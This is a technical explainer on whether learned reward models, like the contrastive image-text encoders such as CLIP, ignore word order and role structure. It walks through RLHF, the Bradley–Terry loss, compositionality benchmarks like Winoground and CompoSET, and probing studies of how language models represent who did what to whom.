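# Are learned reward models insensitive to who did what to whom?

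## How reward models score outputs, and what ignoring structure would mean

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which predicts how much people would like that response to that prompt. Developers use this number to train other models, mainly the language models behind chat assistants and the models that generate pictures from captions. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

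RLHF trains a language model toward outputs that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives "The nurse accused the doctor" and "The doctor accused the nurse" the same score as summaries of the same complaint, training on that score does not reward the language model for reporting correctly who accused whom. Contrastive encoders such as CLIP, which embed images and captions separately and match them by similarity, often fail to make this kind of distinction. Whether reward models also fail depends partly on how they compute their scores.

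### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF was developed for goals that are hard to write as a formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that developers ask people to compare answers because a person may be confident that one answer is better than another without being able to say whether it deserves 7.3 or 8.1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses, and developers score these with the reward model and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

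*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the steps with an early OpenAI project to produce short summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, the researchers gathered candidate summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the post's author, and labellers picked the better of two. This produced a public dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. Each is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. The labels are noisy. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a subset of the comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

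To build the reward model, the team added a small linear head to a language model that it had already fine-tuned to write summaries (the backbone). The backbone turns its input into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and the head computes a weighted sum of those numbers, which is the reward. In the usual design, according to Lambert, the prompt and response go into the model as one text, and the head uses the hidden state at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Information about the response can therefore affect the reward only through that one vector, which the head reduces to a single number.

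The policy does not maximise this number alone. For a post x and a summary y, Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π the policy, π₀ the model from which the policy started, and β a positive constant. The second term is a penalty for drift. A summary that the policy now produces ten times as readily as the starting model did costs 2.3β, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it holds the outputs close to the sort that the reward model met in training. With a large β the policy stays near home, and with a small one it can chase reward further.

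People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating examples.

The same recipe applies to images with little change. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the prompt as the condition given to a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps, and the policy as a fine-tuned copy of that model. Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-n selection, they generate n responses and keep the one with the highest reward.

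RLHF is now only one part of a language model's training after the initial stage. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Learned reward models matter most where no such check exists.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Fitting a reward model means turning "a person preferred this one" into an adjustment of the model's weights. The standard device is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If one writes each strength as e to the power of a score r, the probability becomes

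P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The training loss on one preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label the person actually chose:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen summary 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model's probability for the human choice is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, so it tends to raise chosen responses above rejected ones. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss. The overall level of the scores is one of several things the loss does not determine.

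If two responses get equal scores, each has a predicted probability of exactly one half of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69 whichever one the person preferred.

### A scorer that ignores arrangement

The idea of scoring a text by its contents, without regard to their order, is much older than RLHF. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, in *Thumbs up?*, used it to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They fixed a list of features f₁, …, fₘ, for example the word "still", and represented each review by the counts n₁, …, nₘ of how often each feature occurred in it. A *bag-of-features scorer* is any scorer whose output depends on its input only through such counts:

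s(z) = g(n₁(z), …, nₘ(z)).

If a reward model ignored structure, its score would depend only on two multisets of features, one for the prompt and one for the response. A multiset records which features occur and how many times.

The definition doesn't require g to be simple or to add up weights. One common way to represent a sentence is to average the vectors of its words, and *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (2023) classes such models as invariant to word order. Multiplying the word vectors component by component also gives equal meanings to strings with the same words in different orders, which *The Frobenius anatomy of word meanings I* (2014) counts as a serious fault of that method. A deep network that took only the counts as input would also be a bag-of-features scorer.

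Two inputs with the same counts therefore get the same score. "The nurse accused the doctor" and "The doctor accused the nurse" each contain "the" twice and "nurse", "accused" and "doctor" once. Swapping the one who acts and the one acted upon is a *role reversal*, and it does not change the bag of words. *Discrete Component Analysis* gives the number of sequences that share a bag as the factorial of the total count divided by the product of the factorials of the separate counts, which here is 5!/2! = 60. All 60 orderings must get the same score, including the two grammatical sentences and nonsense such as "doctor the the accused nurse".

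A reward model that ignores structure would also miss an *attribute swap*, which exchanges properties between two objects. "Red cube, blue ball" and "blue cube, red ball" contain the same four words. Similarly, if the outputs are pictures and the features are "something red", "something blue", "a cube" and "a ball", the picture that fits the caption and the picture with the colours exchanged have the same features.

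A bag-of-words scorer would learn nothing from labelled role reversals, however many were added to its training data. When the two responses in a preference pair are rearrangements of the same words, their scores are equal for every setting of the weights. The loss on that pair therefore stays at 0.69, and its gradient, which training uses to update the weights, is zero.

A bag-of-words scorer can also give different scores to sentences with the same meaning. "The doctor was accused by the nurse" means the same as "The nurse accused the doctor" but adds the words "was" and "by", and the score changes if either carries any weight. Yet "The doctor accused the nurse", which reverses the roles, gets the same score as "The nurse accused the doctor" because it contains the same words.

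### Why negation is a different test

Putting "not" into a sentence adds a feature, so a bag-of-features scorer can respond to it. A change in score after a negation is therefore weak evidence that the scorer handles negation properly.

The simplest bag scorer adds up one weight per word. Suppose "safe" has weight +2, "dangerous" −2 and "not" −0.5, and that a correct reward favours things that are safe. Adding "not" to "safe" correctly lowers the score from 2 to 1.5. But "not dangerous" scores −2.5, so the scorer wrongly ranks it 4 points below "not safe". Under the Bradley–Terry model, that margin corresponds to a 98% probability that "not safe" is the better output.

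Changing the weight of "not" would not fix this. The word shifts the scores of both phrases by the same amount, so the gap of 4 between "safe" and "dangerous" stays the same. Negation should reverse the contribution of the word it applies to, and a sum of separate weights cannot do that.

A more flexible g could order "not safe" and "not dangerous" correctly by flipping the sign of "safe" and "dangerous" whenever the count of "not" is odd. But it would still give "safe, not dangerous" and "dangerous, not safe" the same score, as any bag-of-words model must, additive or not, because the two phrases contain the same three words. Inserting a "not" and moving a "not" are therefore separate tests. Only moving it works like a role reversal, which also keeps the same words and changes their order.

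Pang and colleagues handled negation by changing the features. They tagged every word between a negation word and the next punctuation mark, so "safe" in "not safe" became a separate feature, NOT_safe, with its own weight. If NOT_safe has a weight of −2, NOT_dangerous has +2, and "not" stays at −0.5, then "not safe" scores −2.5 and "not dangerous" scores 1.5, which is the right order.

Strictly speaking, the result is still a bag, but its features now encode some of the arrangement. Using pairs of adjacent words as features does this more generally. The original accusation contains the pair "nurse accused" and its reversal contains "doctor accused", so a bag of word pairs can tell them apart. It can't distinguish "The nurse from Leeds accused the doctor from Leeds" from its reversal, because swapping "nurse" and "doctor" leaves the same collection of pairs. Triples would separate those two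 sentences ("accused the doctor" against "accused the nurse"), but some longer sentences contain the same triples as their reversals. If each whole text is treated as a single feature, every scorer is a bag-of-features scorer.

The claim that a reward model treats its input as a bag of features is therefore meaningful only once someone specifies the features. Single words, or single objects and colours, are the natural choice, because role reversals and attribute swaps leave the set of them unchanged. The claim is also about the model's behaviour, not its design. Transformers, the networks on which current language models are built, take word order as an input, so a reward model built on one is not a bag scorer by design, though it may act very much like one on some inputs.

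Ordinary accuracy figures are a poor guide to whether a reward model uses structure. On 1,400 film reviews, the best classifier that Pang and colleagues trained on single words was right 82.9% of the time. Adding word pairs brought no gain (82.7%), and removing the tag that marked negated words made a negligible difference. Sentiment in reviews may be unusually easy to judge from word counts. Still, a scorer can do well on everyday data while almost ignoring how words are arranged, because the correct score seldom depends on it.

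### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The reward model ignores who did what to whom" can mean at least three things, which require different evidence and have different possible fixes.

Ignoring structure can mean that the model does not represent the roles at all. The hidden states for "The nurse accused the doctor" and "The doctor accused the nurse" would then be identical, or too similar to tell who accused whom. No linear head could separate the two sentences.

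Ignoring structure can also mean that the model represents the roles but the score does not use them. For example, a hidden state of two numbers might be (1.5, 1) when the nurse is the accuser and (1.5, −1) when the doctor is. The second number records the roles, but if the head has weights (1, 0), both sentences score 1.5. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, drew this distinction for CLIP, whose embeddings record which colour belongs to which object, although its matching score uses almost none of that information. They point out that missing information calls for retraining the encoder, whereas a light adjustment may be enough to bring unused information into the score.

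The boundary is less sharp in a reward model than in this toy case. Fine-tuning usually changes the backbone as well as the head, so the middle layers may carry information about roles that the final hidden state has lost. Researchers who claim that a reward model encodes roles should therefore specify where in the network it does so.

The weakest reading is that the score depends on the roles, but too little for them to outweigh other features. With the head's weights changed to (1, 0.15), the two accusations score 1.65 and 1.35. If the nurse was the accuser, the reward model now ranks the pair correctly, with 57% confidence. But if the mistaken summary is also longer, and its length adds a point, it scores 2.35 and ranks above the correct one.

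If a reward model gives the same score to two responses that differ only in who did what to whom, its hidden state may lack that information, or the information may be there but not affect the score. Telling these apart requires examining the hidden state. A correct ranking rules out both explanations, but it is little evidence of how the model scores responses that also differ in other ways, as responses in training nearly always do.

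There is evidence that a preference for length can outweigh content in a reward model's scores, though it concerns improvements in general and not roles in particular. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their larger model did so 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. Both fell, but the gap between them widened from about one percentage point to about fourteen. The reward model was plainly sensitive to the improvements, but its preference for length often outweighed them.

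## Why contrastive image-text encoders confuse swapped captions

Contrastive image-text encoders are the best-studied learned scorers that recognise the parts of an input but are insensitive to how those parts fit together. The best known is CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that rates how well a caption fits a picture. For a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, CLIP will usually score "a red cube and a blue ball" above "a green cone", but it may score "a blue cube and a red ball" just as high as the correct caption. Whether to expect the same mistake from a reward model depends on why CLIP makes it.

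### The contrastive objective

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for captions. Each turns its input into a vector of length 1, and the score of a pair is the inner product of the two vectors, which is their cosine similarity. Neither network has access to the other's input, so the inner product is the only step that combines information from the picture and the caption.

Training uses images that already have captions, about 400 million of them in CLIP's case, in batches of N pairs. The networks encode everything in the batch, and the inner products fill an N × N table, in which Sⱼₖ is the score of image j with caption k. For image j the loss is

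lossⱼ = −log [ exp(τSⱼⱼ) / Σₖ exp(τSⱼₖ) ],

where τ is a positive scale factor. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption out of the N on offer. A second loss does the same for each caption over the N images, and training lowers the average of the two. With only two captions in the batch, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry loss on the difference between their scaled scores.

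Suppose a training batch contains captioned images of a horse eating grass, a man mending a bicycle, a bowl of soup and a snowy street. The word "horse" is enough to match the first image to its caption, so word order adds nothing. CLIP's batches held about 32,000 pairs, so several captions might mention horses, but "the grass is eating the horse" would almost never be among them. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argued that ignoring word order is therefore a good shortcut for the contrastive objective.

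Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, worked out how good. Lo's simplified setting has one wrong caption per image. Let π be the probability that this caption is the right one with its attributes swapped, and π′ the probability that it uses the same words by accident. Now take any scorer and replace each of its scores by the average over all captions with the same words, which makes it a bag-of-words scorer. The loss rises by at most

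(π + π′) log 2 + exp(−(Δ − 2R)).

Here Δ is a margin by which the original scorer always separates captions with different words, and R limits how much its scores vary among captions with the same words. The exponential term is tiny when captions with different words are easy to tell apart. If one wrong caption in 10,000 shares its words with the right one, the first term is 0.00007, while a scorer that guesses has a loss of 0.69. A scorer that gets every attribute backwards has a loss nearly as low, about π times the average margin between a caption and its swap.

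### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), published a year after CLIP, was the first widely used test of the problem. Four expert annotators assembled its 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, and each matches a different photograph. In one example, the first caption describes a tree inside a shopping cart, and the second describes a cart up in a tree.

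A model scores all four pairings. It passes the text test if, for each image, the right caption scores higher than the wrong one. It passes the image test if, for each caption, the right image scores higher. It passes the group test if it passes both. Random scores pass the text test 25% of the time, since two independent comparisons must come out right, and the image test equally often. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) shows that they pass the group test 16.7% of the time, because a model passes exactly when both correct pairings outrank both wrong ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings of four scores.

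CLIP scored 30.75% on text, 10.5% on images and 8% on groups, while crowd workers scored 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5%. No model reached chance on the group score, and the best, VinVL, got 14.5%.

Scores below chance look like evidence that a model has the arrangement backwards, but there is a duller explanation. One can always write the four scores of an example as

s(C, I) = u(C) + v(I) ± m/2,

with a plus for correct pairings and a minus for wrong ones. The term u depends on the caption alone, v on the image alone, and m measures how far the score responds to the match between them. A little algebra shows that the model passes the text test exactly when m is larger than the difference between the two values of u, and the image test exactly when m is larger than the difference between the two values of v. A model could therefore have a small, correct m on all 400 examples and still score zero,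 because one photograph in each pair scores higher with any caption. Thrush and colleagues saw something like this in examples whose two photographs came from the same series. Most models had a group score of zero there, which they put down to a model choosing one image whatever the caption.

Winoground is also small, and some of its examples test other things. A few depend on idiom or common sense, and some swaps change a word's part of speech, as in "fire truck" and "truck fire".

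### Relations, attributes and word order

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, with more than 50,000 cases. Each case in its two main tests has one image and two captions, so chance accuracy is 50%. The relation test reverses roles ("the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse"), and the attribute test swaps properties ("the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door"). CLIP's accuracy was 59% on relations, averaged across relations, and 62% on attributes. It was 49% on "to the left of" and "to the right of", which made up nearly two-thirds of the relation cases.

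The order test gives a model the original caption and four scrambled versions of it, which makes chance 20%. On captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, CLIP picked the original 46% of the time, so its scores were at least somewhat sensitive to word order. Two other models, BLIP and FLAVA, picked it 32% and 4% of the time.

The usual benchmarks missed this large weakness because they mostly measure retrieval, in which a model must find the image that goes with a caption, and models can do much of this without word order. The researchers shuffled all the words in every COCO caption and ran the test again. CLIP ranked the right image first among 5,000 for 30.1% of the original captions and 20.5% of the shuffled ones, which is still about a thousand times the rate of guessing. BLIP fell from 63.5% to 50.5%. The paper calls such losses marginal, although CLIP lost about a third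 of its successes. Still, most of the score survives without any word order, and retrieval is also the task on which contrastive training is based.

To address this, they added the missing captions to the training data. For each caption they generated a *hard negative*, a false caption that differs from the true one only by a small edit. Here the edit swapped two nouns, adjectives or phrases. A batch of N images then had 2N captions. The added captions had no matching images, so they were used only in the loss that trains the model to pick the right caption for each image. The researchers also added photographs that closely resembled those already in the batch.

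NegCLIP, the version of CLIP fine-tuned this way, improved from 59% to 81% on relations, from 62% to 71% on attributes and from 46% to 86% on word order in COCO captions. A control fine-tuned on the same images without the hard negatives reached 63%, 65% and 36%, so most of the improvement came from the hard negatives rather than the additional training.

The repair looks less complete when the results are broken down by relation. Accuracy on "wearing" rose from 47% to 99% and on "riding" from 71% to 98%, but on left and right it stayed at 50%. "In front of" improved from 54% to 75%, while "behind" fell from 56% to 29%. "Wearing" and "riding" likely improved so much because a sentence like "the shirt is wearing the man" is odd whatever the image shows, so the text encoder can learn to penalize it without using the image. "The lamp is to the left of the chair" is as plausible as its reverse,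 so the model needs the image to tell which is correct. A fixed preference for naming one kind of object first would also produce the opposite changes in "in front of" and "behind".

### Edits that leave the meaning alone

A second drawback of training with hard negatives is that every edited caption is false, so an encoder can lower its loss by learning to detect edits. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with *hard positives*, small edits that keep a caption true.

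One example is a picture of brown grass. CLIP scored the caption "brown grass" at 0.236, the false caption "blue grass" at 0.240 and the reworded "chestnut grass" at 0.249. An encoder fine-tuned on hard negatives scored them at 0.152, 0.143 and 0.134. Unlike CLIP, it correctly ranked "brown grass" above "blue grass", but it also ranked the true caption "chestnut grass" below "blue grass".

The main test gives each image three captions: the original, a reworded one that is still true (a hard positive), and an edited one that is false (a hard negative). A model passes if it scores both true captions above the false one, which would happen 33% of the time by chance. When the edits replaced a word or phrase, the lead of an encoder called DAC-LLM over CLIP fell from 26 points on the usual two-caption test (87.6% against 61.6%) to 2 points on the three-caption test (48.9% against 46.8%). Both models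 scored lower partly because the second test is stricter, but that does not explain why DAC-LLM lost most of its lead. On average, DAC-LLM scored the hard positives slightly lower (0.131) than the hard negatives (0.134).

NegCLIP did better on swaps. For these, the hard positive changes the order of the phrases but keeps each adjective with its noun, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat". NegCLIP's lead over CLIP shrank only from 10 points to 7, so most of what it had learned about swapped attributes still applied when a caption was reordered without changing its meaning.

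Kamath and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on both hard negatives and harmless edits, with about 590,000 of each. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this raised the score on the three-caption test from 55.7% to 58.0% for replacements and from 60.5% to 61.1% for swaps. People scored 97% on replacements and 100% on swaps. A version trained only on swaps did much worse on replacements, so whatever the encoders learned about harmless edits was specific to the kind of edit.

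### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

Newer encoders have improved, but less on swaps than on other tests. Delisle and Perona ran 22 encoders on ten benchmarks, and the table gives some of their results as percentages. In SugarCrepe, a model chooses between a true caption and a fluent false one. SugarCrepe++ adds a second true caption in different words, and *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that a model can then no longer find the false caption from differences in wording alone.

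| Encoder | Winoground, group | CompoSET, group | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP B/32 (2021) | 7.5 | 4.4 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
| NegCLIP (2022) | 8.0 | 7.0 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| CLoVe (2024) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 84.9 | 56.1 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M (2025) | 15.2 | 13.9 | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| MetaCLIP 2 H/14 (2025) | 11.0 | 8.9 | 80.2 | 69.3 |

CLoVe, like NegCLIP, learned from hard negatives. It has the highest SugarCrepe score in the table and the lowest SugarCrepe++ score, the same pattern that Kamath and colleagues found. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports a similar reversal with its encoder, C²LIP, which learned only from ordinary captions. C²LIP scored below NegCLIP and DAC-LLM on some parts of SugarCrepe but above both on SugarCrepe++.

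Delisle and Perona's own benchmark, CompoSET, has 1,776 examples, each with a generated scene, a copy with one detail edited, and a caption for each image. The edit changes only 8% of the pixels on average, compared with 97% in most earlier benchmarks, where the two images often show different scenes. All 22 encoders scored below chance on CompoSET.

When an edit gave one object a new colour, the encoders' group scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 encoders scored 5.8% or less. The exception, DreamLIP, which learned from several detailed captions per image, scored 18.6%. So the encoders often detected that a colour had appeared or disappeared, but seldom which object had it. A weak response to the right pairing, outweighed by differences between the two images or the two captions, would also produce very low scores, so the scores don't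 establish Delisle and Perona's conclusion that encoders systematically favour the wrong pairing.

Nearly all of this evidence is about attributes. CompoSET has only 45 examples in which two characters swap roles, too few to conclude much about who did what to whom.

### Where the pairing is lost

Koishigarina and colleagues found evidence that CLIP's embeddings record which colour belongs to which object, though its score hardly uses this information. Using scenes with two objects, they trained linear classifiers on CLIP's frozen image and caption embeddings separately, with one classifier per type of object to name that object's colour. They tested the classifiers on pairings of colour and object that were absent from the training data. On simple rendered shapes with eight possible colours, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from the image embedding and 100% from the caption embedding.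 But when CLIP itself had to choose between the correct caption and the swapped one, it was right 56% of the time.

The classifier results need careful interpretation. Guessing gives 12%, but the same kind of classifier reached 66% on images and 85% on captions when the researchers trained encoders only to report which attributes were present, with no reward for pairing them. A linear classifier can evidently recover a good deal of information from a large vector even when the encoder wasn't trained to store it there.

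Their next experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the score itself. They froze both encoders and trained a matrix A, using swapped captions as negatives, to multiply the caption vector before taking the inner product. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the shapes and from 63% to 82% on the role reversals of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. The latter is about level with NegCLIP, which retrained all of CLIP.

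Two vectors can both encode a pairing even when their inner product does not depend on it. As a toy example, suppose the unnormalized image vector is (1, b, 0), where b is +1 if the cube is red in the image and −1 if it is blue. The caption vector is (1, 0, t), where t is +1 if the cube is red in the caption and −1 if it is blue. The inner product is 1 whether or not the image and caption match. Applying a matrix that moves t to the second position changes the inner product to 1 + bt, which is 2 when they match and 0 when they do not. In CLIP, the directions that encode colour in images and captions are only partly misaligned, with cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.20 before the adjustment and 0.65 to 0.78 after it.

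*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object, but found no simple rule for building the vector of "red cube" from "red" and "cube". The researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of colours and shapes, then tested them on combinations left out of training. They could identify the objects from the predicted image embeddings at most 20% of the time. Training may have failed to align the image and text encoders because each in effect memorised its objects one by one, which would make their vectors for a new object unlikely to match.

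The same researchers trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes and obtained nearly perfect pairing on objects absent from training, provided the training data covered enough combinations. With 400 possible objects, the training data had to include about half. This is evidence against the view that a single similarity score can't capture the pairing. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) had argued for that view on geometric grounds, under conditions such as pictures of one object in different colours lying close together. Lo showed that vectors meeting the basic requirements for pairing exist, so any proof of impossibility needs further assumptions.

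Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, also attribute the confusion more to how the similarity score is computed than to the encoders. They cut each image into crops and each caption into phrases such as "black cat", matched every phrase to its best crop, and averaged the similarities. With the encoders frozen, average group scores on swaps rose from 1–9% to 25–56%. Colour improved most, while size and quantity stayed below 21%. However, cropping makes the task easier, because a crop with one animal in it contains no other animal to confuse it with. The result therefore mainly shows that the encoders can recognise a black cat on its own. A small network trained to align the frozen encoders' outputs for image patches and words provides stronger evidence. It used no crops or parsed phrases, and it also brought large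 gains on scenes unlike its training data.

### What a reward model would have to share

CLIP encodes the image and caption separately. A text reward model usually processes the prompt and response together, so the prompt can affect how it processes the response. Some image reward models were built from CLIP and are closer to it in this respect, as are the contrastive encoders that some researchers have used directly as rewards for agents. But separate encoding is probably not the main cause of the confusion over swapped captions. Several of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested, including VinVL, processed the image and caption together and still fell below chance on the group score. Later models that process both together have had mixed results. On 200 of the CompoSET examples, with a different scoring method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%.

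CLIP's score is also a similarity between an image vector and a text vector, so information affects it only if both vectors encode it in matching directions. By contrast, a reward model's linear head, like the linear classifiers that read colours out of CLIP's embeddings, can learn to use any direction that helps reduce its training loss.

Whether training makes a reward model sensitive to word arrangement depends on the data, and this is where reward models most resemble CLIP. Lo's bound holds for any scorer architecture, and it uses the same logistic loss on score differences as reward models. If few preference pairs can be decided only by word arrangement, learning it might reduce a reward model's loss as little as it did CLIP's. But the bound assumes that all other comparisons are easy. Preference pairs are often close calls between two decent answers, and then the exponential term is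 no longer small and the guarantee weakens.

A text reward model also differs from CLIP in that it starts as a language model already trained to predict text, a task that constantly depends on word order. CLIP's encoders were trained only to match captions to images. Language-model pretraining may not be enough by itself to prevent the confusion, since Jina-embeddings-v4, one of the 22 encoders that scored below chance on CompoSET, was built on a generative model that takes both text and images as input.

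## What language models represent about roles and negation

The main objection to the comparison with CLIP is that text reward models start out as language models and process the prompt and response together. Who did what to whom often affects what comes next in a text, so training to predict text encourages language models to track roles, and a reward model could inherit that ability.

The head computes the reward from the hidden state at the last token, so the information would have to reach that state. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) explains that the last token is used because each token can receive information only from the tokens before it, so the last one can receive information from the whole response. The objection therefore depends on what language models store in that vector.

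### Sentences with the roles reversed

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four models: BERT (110 million parameters), GPT-2 Small (117 million), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Persimmon (8 billion). BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while the other three predict the next word. All four are small and old by the standards of 2026, and none had preference training.

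The first experiment started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". Either person could plausibly have saved the other, so the nouns do not give the roles away. The researchers wrote four variants of each sentence:

| Variant | Roles | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Passive |
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | Active |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Active, near-synonyms |
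| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | Passive, near-synonyms |

Researchers compared sentences by the cosine similarity of their last-layer vectors, taken at the full stop (in BERT, at a special token that opens the text). In all four models tested, the sentence with reversed roles tended to be closer to the original than the passive sentence with the same meaning was. This happened in 77–91% of sentence sets for Llama 2 and 95–100% for BERT (95% confidence intervals).

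People judged the sentences differently. The 117 participants rated the passive as much more similar to the original than the reversed sentence was. They rated the reversed sentence about as low as the variant that changed everything.

Denning and colleagues concluded that syntax influences the vectors more than roles do. Shared vocabulary would explain the result equally well. The reversed sentence has the same words as the original, the passive adds "was" and "by", and the other two variants replace the nouns and the verb. A model that averaged word vectors would probably rank the four variants in the same order as these models did.

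Overall similarity is also a crude guide to what a reward model could use, because a linear head can rely on a single direction in the vector. The second experiment therefore tested whether any part of the hidden state encodes roles. Its 1,200 sentences about giving combined 12 constructions, two role assignments and 50 sets of words. The constructions ranged from "the man gave the woman the milk" to "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". A linear classifier was trained to predict whether two sentences had the same roles from the difference between their vectors. It was trained on ten constructions and tested on the other two, so a rule that worked for only one construction would not help.

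Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged between 59% and 67%, but its results ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions the researchers held out. The classifier evidently relied on cues that worked for some constructions but produced errors on others. As a rough human comparison, about 70% of participants rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles.

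Other work has found more role information, but in easier material. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*) trained language models of up to 57 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, on Wikipedia text. They then froze everything except the word embeddings and trained a linear layer to find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. The overlap with the correct answers was 36–45 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 24–26 when the frozen layers were random and 45–66 when the whole model was fine-tuned on the task. Pretraining thus supplied part of what the task needed. But some of this score may come from plausibility, since a dog can take a walk but not the other way around. Denning and colleagues chose reversible sentences to rule that out.

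### Attention heads that follow the roles

Denning and colleagues found much clearer evidence of roles in BERT's attention heads. An attention head determines how much each token draws on each other token when the network updates its hidden state. The researchers gave the classifier only one head's attention weights between the main words of each sentence. With the best of BERT's 144 heads, the classifier was 79% accurate on the held-out constructions, and its accuracy hardly depended on how much the two sentences differed in form. In that head, the verb drew more on the giver than on the receiver in most constructions, whether active or passive. They tested only BERT's heads because the method needed heads that attend to both earlier and later words.

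So BERT could extract the roles, although its sentence vector showed little sign of them. Extracting roles would help a reward model only if the information affected later computation, and an attention pattern is weak evidence that it does. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested for such an effect in GPT-2 Small, which has four heads that consistently link verbs to their subjects. Given "The flower by the bed is", the model should favour "blooming" over "made". They forced the four heads to attend only to "bed" and scored the model's preference from 0 (as if the bed were the subject) to 1 (as if the flower were the only noun). The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject.

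The same intervention on four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, or 3.5% on a second measure that covered all possible next words. The subject heads therefore have some influence, but GPT-2 must also get information about the subject in other ways. This weakens the argument for reading roles off attention patterns, but not the argument that language models use grammatical structure, since a score of 0.94 means that GPT-2 nearly always predicted the next word from the right noun.

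### Words tied to their roles

A vector can record who did what to whom if it combines each word with its role before adding the words together. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, proposed that language models do this. On their account, the hidden state for "The nurse accused the doctor" is, up to a linear transformation,

h = nurse ⊗ subject + accused ⊗ verb + doctor ⊗ object.

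Each name stands for a vector, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first vector by every entry of the second. Reversing the roles gives a different state h′, and subtracting it leaves

h − h′ = (nurse − doctor) ⊗ (subject − object).

If the subject and object vectors were equal, this difference would be zero and the two accusations would be indistinguishable, as they are in a bag of words. If the role vectors are similar but not equal, the difference is small but still usable. Suppose the two nouns have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the two role vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The noun parts of h and h′ then also have a cosine similarity of 0.9, yet a linear readout can recover the subject exactly. So the high similarities in Denning and colleagues' first experiment are compatible with role information that a linear head could use.

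Zhang and McCoy tested the proposal on 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted the formula to the final-layer state at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, where it accounted for 64–74% of the variance. It accounted for 90–94% in three sentence-embedding models. Linear classifiers identified the subject and the object with high accuracy in all six models. In the embedding models they were right 96–99.9% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. The formula also worked for combinations of word and role left out of the fitting, whereas Uselis and colleagues found no comparable rule for new combinations of colour and shape in CLIP.

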